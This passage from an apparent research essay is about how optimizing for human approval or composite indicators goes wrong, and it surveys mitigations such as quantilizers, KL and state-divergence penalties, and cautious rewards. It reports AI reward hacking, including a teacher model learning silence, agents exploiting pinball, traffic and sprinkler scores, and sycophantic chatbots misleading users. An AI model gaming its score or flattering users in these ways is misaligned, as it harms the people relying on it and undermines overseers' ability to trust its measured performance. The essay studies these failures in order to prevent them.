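To test selection directly, the same researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that scored highest with an evaluator like those used to train Claude. Selecting harder didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, so the evaluator apparently neither favored them, as users did, nor penalized them. Best-of-32 is only about 2.5 nats of optimization pressure, so the result doesn't rule out that a harder search would produce more disempowering replies.

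Conversations can also please people without doing them much good. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that this experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. But in another experiment that *Tailored to you* describes, few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

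Flattery from an AI may also change how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. If flattery makes talking to friends less satisfying by comparison, users could rate a chatbot more highly relative to their friends while their own lives get worse.

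### Whether human values fail in unfamiliar situations

Images designed to fool machines can also slightly influence people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers pairs of subtly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The volunteers were slightly but reliably more likely than chance to choose the one altered to look like a cat to a machine. The effect is much too small to make anyone mistake a vase for a cat, and it concerns perception, so it is weak evidence about values.

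Wei Dai, who suggested that human values may have adversarial examples too, used to think of people's bad judgements as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He came to think that people may judge sensibly only within a small, poorly defined range of situations, and badly outside it. An AI trying to help could then struggle with any choice outside that range, because it wouldn't know what people would want on reflection, and asking them might corrupt their values. He gives cults and conspiracy theories as examples of people already exploiting one another's judgement.

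One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and should often notice when a situation is too strange for their intuitions. Such reasoning has worked in modern environments very different from those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to familiar ones. Dai granted that people might reach the right conclusions with enough time and friendly discussion. But he expected some wrong arguments to be extremely persuasive, and noted that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe.

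Human judgement has held up in modern life, which is reassuring, but this is a fairly weak test because nobody chose cities and offices from billions of alternatives for their power to win approval. Slot machines and cults have been through more selection of that kind, since the ones that fail to hold people's attention tend to disappear, and people have judged them less well.

Other researchers accept that people have such weaknesses but doubt that they are the most urgent problem. Some would have an AI defer to an idealized version of its users, such as the same people after they had deliberated for a long time in a safe environment. This could avoid many bad judgements, but the AI would have to predict what those people would conclude, so the judgements would again depend on a learned model.

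### Approving of a diminished life

A system can also win approval by changing what people want. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10 minus the gap between what they hope for and what they have. Someone who hopes for 8 and has 5 reports a satisfaction of 7. Raising what they have to 8 or lowering their hopes to 5 would bring satisfaction to 10. If hopes are easier to change than housing or health, a system that optimizes for approval will change the hopes.

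Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shrink to fit the available options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox neither chooses nor notices the change. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a city flat becomes available, whereas a preference that merely adapted to having no choice should reverse.

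The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Yet widows in India were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme taught them to see those conditions as unhealthy and unjust. An optimizer that relied on such reports would find little to improve, and more frequent surveys would produce the same sincere answers.

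Nussbaum therefore judges lives by a list of capabilities, such as being able to have good health and to plan one's own life, rather than by satisfaction alone. But someone has to write the list, and outsiders can be wrong about other people's lives. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, warns that observers may dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation when those people have good reasons to value their lives. Contentment with few options therefore doesn't show whether someone has merely adapted. One way to investigate is to offer people the missing options and see whether their preferences change, but a system that controls the options could prevent this.

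### Giving people a better chance to judge

More time would help with many of these errors. Wen and colleagues' experiment depends on this, because the correct answers to its reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Its results are strong evidence against relying on hurried judgement but much weaker evidence about careful judgement. However, training the evaluator on careful labels wasn't enough to keep hurried judges from being misled. The first evaluator in the table learned from people with no time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that hurried judges accepted by 24 percentage points.

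Careful judgement is also slow. If each of the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments took an hour, one person would need about 50 working years to make them all. A large company could afford that for training, but people couldn't spend an hour on each of the billions of options that a strong search might consider.

Debate helps a judge by adding an opponent who looks for mistakes. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using reading questions from the same collection as Wen's group. Two language models argued for opposite answers before a judge who couldn't read the full passage. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with neither the passage nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen's group found that training a single advocate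 made judges less accurate.

This is encouraging, because selection for persuasiveness can apparently help when it applies to both debaters. But each of these questions had a settled answer, and a tool checked the debaters' quotations against the passage. In a debate over whether a life of contented routine is good, there would be no passage to check quotations against.

Delaying judgement gives consequences time to appear. The ratings of Claude suggest that this helps when people can recognize the harm, as with a message they regret, but not when they have adopted a false belief. A long delay also gives the system more time to change the person judging it. Williams and colleagues optimized over up to ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more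 effective as training methods improve.

Hibbard proposed that people alive now judge every possible future. Asking people before the system changes them, as this proposal does, would prevent the system from secretly lowering their hopes. Someone who hopes for 8 would probably reject a plan to make them content with 5. But the system would then have an incentive to describe the plan in whatever way wins approval. If a chatbot can mislead people about their own past quarrels, it may also be able to mislead them about the future. People may also reject changes that they would later be glad of. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, might not have asked for a programme that would make them angry about their water.

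Requiring approval both before and after a change would block more bad plans, along with some good ones. It could still let through a long series of small losses. If hopes fall by 1% a year and people accept each year's change, hopes will halve in about 69 years, even though no one approved of halving them. Developers could prevent this by having people compare every plan with the hopes they held in the first year, but that would bind later generations to standards they may have good reasons to abandon.

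## Targets made of many social indicators

Approval is a single measure, and a system can raise it by lowering people's hopes. Nussbaum's list of capabilities suggests scoring health, education, income, safety and freedom separately and then combining the results, which should be harder to game. Lowering people's hopes would not raise their health scores, and sedating them would reduce their scores for education and work. Governments already do something similar, often judging hospitals, universities and whole countries on dozens of indicators.

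### What happens to the things left out

In what economists call a principal–agent problem, a principal rewards an agent whose work it can only partly observe. Marklund and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the problem of specifying an AI's goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to spend more time on the basic skills the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

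Suppose the teacher does some unmeasured work without extra pay, and the test measures basic skills exactly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

b = v₁ − k × v₂

Here v₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. With v₁ = 10, v₂ = 15 and k = 0.8, the formula gives −2, so the school should pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, k is negative and the best bonus is larger than v₁.

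Adding indicators helps by measuring more of the work, but it doesn't protect the work that is still unmeasured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor who doesn't mind how the working day is divided. On a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to split the day between speed and attention to detail. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor does better by spending the whole day on speed. Bonuses for 49 other measurable tasks would draw time away from attention to detail in the same way.

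*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for machines. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a score that depends on only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up a limited resource. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score will be at its minimum, because lowering those attributes frees resources that the robot can use to raise its score.

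Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and wellbeing start at 7, the total is 16. A robot that scores only revenue and engagement could at first raise the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But it would keep going until revenue and engagement reached 7.1 and the other two reached zero, for a total of 14.1.

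Adding diversity to the score would raise the final total to 17.3, although wellbeing would still fall to zero. If the score included 99 of 100 attributes, the robot would reach 99.5% of the best possible total. A long list of indicators therefore protects very well if the parts of a good life simply add up, but much less well if some parts are essential. For example, if the score leaves out people's ability to refuse the plans made for them, high scores on the other 99 attributes may not make up for losing it.

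A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition is plausible for wellbeing, because people usually gain less and less from more of the same thing. The second holds for some attributes, such as freedom from pain, since pain can get very bad, but not for others, such as the number of friends a person has, which can't fall below zero.

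The model also assumes that the attributes compete, but in real life some support one another. Friendship may improve people's health, for example, so a system that optimized only for health would have a reason to preserve friendships, at least until it found an easier way to keep people healthy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the score at each step to reward the attributes that currently benefit them most per unit of resources. Small steps then improve the total, provided that people update the score quickly enough and the robot never lowers an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. On the website, people would reward revenue and engagement at first and stop once all four attributes were near 5. But if the robot might destroy a lot of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

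### What the formula can protect

The way an index combines its indicators affects which ones are worth improving. Suppose a country scores 0.8 for health, 0.8 for income and 0.2 for education, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and has enough money to raise one score by 0.2.

| Health, income, education | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 (now) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 (money spent on health) | 0.67 | 0.54 |
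| 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 (money spent on education) | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With an arithmetic mean, spending on health or education raises the index equally, so the country can ignore education if health is easier to improve. Under a geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, spending on education raises the index more than three times as much as spending on health. But spending on health still raises the index while education stays at 0.2.

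The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and national income. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula treated the three as perfect substitutes, so a gain in one could fully make up for a loss in another. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defends the change, saying that an improvement now counts for more where a country has less. Zambrano's *An axiomatization of the human development index* (2013) describes the effect as a penalty for low and uneven achievement.

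A formula can't penalize a low score on an indicator it leaves out. Suppose the country in the table also scores 0.8 for political freedom, and its government cuts this to 0.2 while raising health to 1.0. The three-part geometric mean rises from 0.50 to 0.54. With freedom as a fourth part, it would fall from 0.57 to 0.42. Averages can also hide differences between people. Alkire and Foster note that the traditional index gives the same result to any two countries with the same average achievements, however unequally those achievements are distributed within each country.

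### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored and ranked about 190 countries on their business regulation, covering topics such as registering a company, getting electricity and paying taxes. According to an outside review (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, *Doing Business*, 2021), 681 of the Bank's lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, used the report or its indicators in some way.

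The review suggests that some countries made constructive reforms to raise their scores. Others reportedly made easy technical changes, or rejected good advice from the Bank's experts because the index rewarded deregulation. Even the constructive reforms may have changed less than the scores implied. The index relied on experts' estimates of how long an imaginary firm would need to follow every rule. Across countries, its figures for the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated with what real firms reported.

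The false data came from inside the Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that senior leaders and their aides pressed staff to improve China's rank while the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital. The finished 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Staff first considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, but the leadership ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of two cities' results, but this would also have helped China's rivals. A few managers then looked for individual figures that were open to reasonable dispute and could be changed without much effect on other data. They altered three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and its rank to 78th.

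Staff altered data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. According to Alfaro and colleagues, nine of the 15 team members told auditors that they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of them had complied. The Bank ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, strongly denied the investigation's findings (South China Morning Post, *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*).

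The large number of indicators made this manipulation easier because the managers could search through many figures for a few that experts disagreed about and that affected only China. Falsification is also hard to tell apart from error when each change is small and somewhat defensible.

Doing Business also rewarded quick registration as if it were an end rather than a means to a thriving economy, and more indicators of the same kind would not have fixed this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how badly such a score can fail. In a simplified version of its example, an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal but then has to wait about 100 steps before it can try again, so it averages about one point per step. If the score also gives five points for each step spent at a stage on the way to the goal, the agent does best by staying at that stage forever and never reaching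 the goal.

### Hospitals and universities

From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organizations a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004, even though more people were using them. There was also evidence that patients were more satisfied. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting over a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of those on waiting lists had waited that long.

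Hospitals met some waiting-time targets by shifting effort away from other patients. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours once they came inside. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that found little increase in overall hospital activity as waiting times fell. Hospitals were treating patients who had waited longest before others with more urgent needs.

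Some of the figures were also false. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Some of them recorded a suspicious number of responses at just under eight minutes. Nine hospital organizations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had.

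Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Still, a four-hour limit that hospitals meet for most patients is a real benefit, even if some of the reported gain is false. But having 50 targets provided less protection than one might expect, because a small group of key targets mattered most and clinical quality was largely missing. One study Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

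University rankings show how a precise rule can encourage harmful changes. U.S. News & World Report ranks universities by combining many measures, which for years included the shares of small and large classes. In 2009, a Clemson University administrator told a conference that the university had trimmed classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, because classes under 20 earned the most credit. It let classes of 55 grow to 70, because they already counted as large.

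Suppose a university has four classes of 22 students and one of 58. Moving three students from each smaller class into the largest gives four classes of 19 and one of 70. The share of classes under 20 rises from zero to 80%, and the students who stay in the smaller classes benefit a little. But the average student's class grows from 36 to 43, because so many students are now in the largest one.

Columbia University reported inaccurate data. It said that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but lowered the figure to 57% after Michael Thaddeus, one of its mathematics professors, challenged its data in 2022. Its rank fell from second to 18th.

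### Official measures of wellbeing

Some governments measure wellbeing itself. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index combines 33 indicators in nine areas, including health, use of time, culture and psychological wellbeing. Each person gets credit for having enough in an area, but no extra credit for having more. New Zealand presented a Wellbeing Budget in 2019 and in 2020 passed a law requiring its Treasury to report regularly on wellbeing. A Welsh law from 2015 sets seven national wellbeing goals, which the government tracks with about 50 indicators.

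There is little record of anyone gaming these measures, probably because little depends on them. They mostly inform debate and planning, and an official who fails to raise them is unlikely to be dismissed for it. Stakes mattered for the ambulance target, which had existed since 1996. Reported performance jumped only after the target became important to the star ratings in 2002. The Bhutanese, New Zealand and Welsh measures may be better than Doing Business, but the scarcity of recorded gaming doesn't show that they would withstand strong optimization.

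### Combining rewards in machine learning

Developers who train language models also combine several measures into one reward. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a reward built from visible features of an answer, such as its length, repetitiveness and relevance. A gold evaluator checked whether answers improved as this reward rose. To match the gold evaluator, the reward had to favour long, relevant answers to open-ended questions but consistent answers to questions with a definite answer.

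In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues found that when a model optimizes several rewards at once, the point at which overoptimization begins for each reward depends on how the rewards are correlated, so testing each one alone can misidentify that point. They gave each reward a target value instead of maximizing it. During training, the weight on a reward rises while the model is below the target and falls once the model is above it.

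*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains how to find such a target for a single learned evaluator. The method is to train models repeatedly to maximize the evaluator's score, note where the score from a more trustworthy "gold" evaluator stops rising, and choose the most cautious of these points. Setting the target this way requires a gold evaluator, which nobody has for people's lives.

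Targets like these resemble the "enough" levels in Bhutan's index, and they would help in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. If revenue and engagement stopped earning credit at 5, the robot would gain nothing by reducing diversity and wellbeing below 5, though it would also have no reason to keep them at that level. Targets can also discourage further improvement. Bevan and Hood found that ambulance services seemed to aim no higher than their 75% target.

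A related method sets minimums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) considers training that maximizes one main reward while keeping each of the others above a threshold. A minimum of 0.5 for every indicator would reject the country with 0.2 for education, whatever its average. Minimums protect more strongly than a geometric mean, but they still cover only the indicators the developers thought to include.

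Developers also increasingly use rubrics, in which a language model checks an answer against a list of specific criteria and adds up the marks. A good rubric makes it harder to get a high score by doing one thing well, and people can read it to see what is missing. But one model usually marks every item, so an answer that exploits a flaw in that model can earn many marks at once. Similarly, several evaluators trained for the same target can all fail if they share an error. Adding items to a rubric might remove some flaws, but each new item can introduce others.

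### From officials to a stronger optimizer

Officials care about more than their scores. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and stopped operating before the government withdrew its status. They call people who act this way "saints", as distinct from "honest triers", who don't report their failures but don't falsify data either. The workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also do some useful work without a reward for it. A system that cared only about its score wouldn't report its failures or do unrewarded work, so evidence from people may understate the danger.

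The officials also searched much less thoroughly than a powerful optimizer could. World Bank managers found three convenient figures within days. A more capable system could test combinations of thousands of small changes, including changes to how people live that no hospital manager could make.

On the other hand, many officials gamed their targets because they lacked the means to meet them honestly. A hospital with more eye doctors could have seen its new patients without cancelling follow-up appointments. A very capable system might produce enough of everything to make such sacrifices unnecessary. If the website's resource limit rose from 100 to 400, the robot would finish with a total of 28.3, above the old maximum of 20. Diversity and wellbeing would still be zero, because more revenue and engagement would always earn a higher score. The extra resources would help more if each indicator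 had a ceiling, since the system could reach every ceiling and have resources left over.

People exposed the false data in these cases with evidence from outside the score. A whistleblower at the World Bank reported the altered figures, patients told surveyors how long they had waited, and a mathematician compared Columbia's claims with other information about the university. Such evidence is probably more valuable than another indicator in the index, but only while it stays independent, because a system that ran both the hospitals and the patient surveys could make the two sets of figures agree.

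## Keeping the search close to observed human lives

An evaluator's errors do no harm if the optimizer never reaches the states where they occur. The smiling-faces argument assumes that nothing confines the search to states where the evaluator is accurate. Several proposals are meant to confine it by keeping the system close to something familiar, such as lives that people already know to be good or decisions that people ordinarily make.

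### Drawing a narrow boundary

Yudkowsky's proposal, the conservative concept boundary, calls for a rule that is narrow as well as simple. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and 9^999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes only nine numbers, and "all primes between 3 and 19" only seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it is a list rather than a simple rule, and it leaves the system nothing new to make.

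Another example is a machine that has to make a safe burrito. Its developers show it five good burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them won't exclude botulinum toxin unless one of the other things contained it. If the developers add a burrito containing the toxin as a bad example, they still have to think of ricin, and then of radioactive iodine. A conservative rule should exclude all three, because none of the good burritos contained any poison. Penalizing false positives more heavily in training wouldn't achieve this, because the simplest rule produces none on the ten examples.

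The boundary has to be drawn around burritos themselves rather than images of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* includes a story about a robot that learned to recognize when a block was in a slot and then tried to reproduce that result. It held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. Giving the robot data on its joint positions fixed the problem.

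Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, the machine would buy ingredients and cook them instead of using nanotechnology. If only an unusual step would work, the machine would flag it for a person to check.

For wellbeing, a conservative rule might count smiles only on living people whose lives resemble known good ones. That would exclude molecular smileys and wired faces. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to people with up to two hours of company a day, an optimizer confined to that range would choose two hours instead of a disastrous twelve. True wellbeing would then be 3.2, though it would be higher still at five hours.

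Yudkowsky warned that a strong search might find loopholes inside the boundary. In Arbital's example, a conservative planner might use heroin to produce smiles, because people already use it. Unusual combinations are another loophole. Among people with good lives, some sleep only five hours a day, some work eleven and some exercise for four. A rule that checks each range separately would admit a life that combines all three. One suggested repair is to reject any option that is the only one inside the boundary with some special property the search is looking for. But every option the system plans is special in at least one way, because the system planned it.

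Christiano (2016) objected that the proposal leaves unclear what "the concept" is. Suppose a burrito is anything that a process people can actually run would eventually identify as one. A system that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn high rewards by making definite burritos, so ordinary training should be enough. If no such process exists, people can only hope that the system extends the concept as they intended, and Christiano felt "hopeless" about that.

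Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from a few burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal test, and he asked about poisons unknown to the test's builders. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If the judge checks 1% of burritos and uses 50 times the maker's resources on each, checking increases total resource use by half.

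Nobody can run a process that settles how well a life has gone, so wellbeing falls under the case Christiano found hopeless. Yudkowsky's reply is partly persuasive here, because people can recognize a life that resembles known good ones without agreeing on a theory of wellbeing. But they still have to decide which resemblances matter, and a search could exploit a mistake in that decision.

### Quantilizers

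Jessica Taylor's proposal, the *quantilizer*, takes into account how common each option is. It ranks the options in a baseline distribution by score, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. The baseline might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The main guarantee, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is that the expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% is at most 100 times that of the baseline.

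The proof is short. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline. Picking from the top fraction q either rules an action out or raises its probability to at most p(a)/q. Let c(a) be any harm from the action that the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

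If one baseline action in a million is a disaster, picking at random from the top-scoring 1% of baseline actions has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. A maximizer would choose the disaster every time if it had the highest score. But if one baseline action in 1,000 is a disaster, the limit rises to one in ten. Safety therefore depends on how rare disasters are in the baseline, and a baseline drawn from the decisions of past governments would include some that led to wars and famines.

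Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when selection is worth the risk. If the score never understates true value, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm in the baseline. The table applies this bound to normally distributed baseline scores with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

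| Average hidden harm in the baseline | Guarantee from copying the baseline | Guarantee from the top 10% | Guarantee from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 | −2.0 |

The guarantee disappears if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. k could then be small even if ordinary actions do great harm, because equally great benefits cancel it out. Selection could keep the harm and lose the benefits. *when to use quantilization* argues that this applies to a system with a fully general task, because its actions could have complicated effects far into the future. In that case, only copying the baseline has a guarantee.

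Repeated decisions are another weakness. A planner might decide separately about each of a village's ten bus routes. In the baseline, each decision has a 1% chance of closing the route, so the village loses all ten about once in 10^20 times. If closing a route always scores highest, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% each time will close them all. The limit of 100 still applies to harms that add up across decisions, but not to harms that arise from a combination of decisions. Quantilizing whole ten-route plans would avoid this, but the system would have to compare far more options.

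Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three simple games. In each game, a system that maximized a flawed score did badly at the real task. In pinball, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could collect points forever. Quantilizers did better than these maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee should have applied. The quantilizers had to learn from limited samples, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four games.

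### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Chatbot developers usually rely on a penalty for KL divergence from the baseline. Marklund and colleagues proved that gentle pressure of this kind can help even when an evaluator contains very little information. But a limit on KL divergence is much looser than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts the average departure from the baseline rather than the increase in each action's probability.

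A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of its baseline's actions has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from that baseline. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. Another system with the same divergence could cause it 38% of the time. A KL limit rules out an outcome entirely only if the baseline would never produce it.

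Real baselines are also imperfect. A chatbot's baseline is a model trained to predict what people write, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to such an imitator may not keep a system close to people. Suppose carers would never sedate residents to make them look content, but the imitator's training data included no care home like this one, and it gives sedation a 1% chance. A system that always sedates the residents has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the carers.

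The paper proves that an ideal imitator would leave openings of this kind. The imitator assigns weight to every rule that a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter rules. For every rule that describes how people behave, there is a slightly longer one that produces the same behavior until something unprecedented happens, then pursues the highest score. The two rules fit all past records equally well, so those records don't reduce the longer rule's weight relative to the shorter one's. If the longer rule is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the shorter rule's, and switching to it adds only about 14 nats of divergence from the imitator, however long the system then pursues the score. More records barely help, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

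Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, which served as the baseline and played a student. They trained another system to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher could diverge from the baseline by up to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this less consistently.

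A divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough for a system to always do something that the baseline does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained baseline better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Making conversations longer without increasing the total divergence allowed did not make silence less frequent, even though the average divergence per word fell. The systems were too weak to test the theorem directly, but the experiment does show that a small divergence can produce a simple, unhelpful habit.

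The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible rule assigns it. If three plausible rules give sedation a chance of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. It tends to ask less often over time. If the correct rule is among the plausible ones, a system that stays within a given divergence of this imitator also stays at least that close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

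### Measuring where the system ends up

Small changes in a system's actions can add up to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a system that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients and whose score counts the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps the system's actions close to the baseline but moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The earlier example in which people's hopes fall by 1% a year works the same way.

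The researchers therefore measure divergence over the states a system visits as well as its actions. They use a measure called χ², which is the average, over everything the system visits, of how many times more common it has become than under the baseline, minus one. If r is the correlation between score and true value under the baseline, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

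with both gains in baseline standard deviations. This holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the situation.

For example, suppose a system visits only the top-scoring 10% of states, each ten times as often as the baseline does. Then χ² is 9. If scores are normally distributed, the average score rises by about 1.75 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. For the top 1%, χ² is 99, and the formula guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above about 0.96.

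Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations with flawed scores. In a traffic simulation, the score was average speed, and the unrestricted system blocked a motorway's on-ramps so the cars already on it could go faster. In a gardening game, the score also rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Higher numbers in the table mean better true performance.

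| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gardening | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin experiment, the penalty on states achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true goal, while the penalty on actions achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on states achieved only 11%. These results somewhat overstate what developers of a wellbeing system could expect, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true performance, which those developers could not measure.

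For a chatbot that gives one reply, actions and states are effectively the same. The distinction matters more for systems that act over many steps, such as one that arranged people's lives. The method would detect a gradual decline in people's hopes only if the description of each state included them.

### Marking down uncertain scores

Developers can also let the system travel further but lower the score wherever the evaluator is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary evaluator returns a single number and gives no principled measure of its uncertainty. They would have it return a range of possible values with probabilities, which a formula then turns into a cautious score:

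cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−value/β))

In the earlier example, the care homes with laughing residents all scored 7.5, though 90% of them were truly at 8 and 10% at 3. With β = 1, their cautious score is 5.2, so an optimizer would instead select a home that is certainly at 6. A very large β brings the score back to the average, and a very small one lowers it to the worst case, 3. The same formula covers the usual ways of combining several evaluators cautiously.

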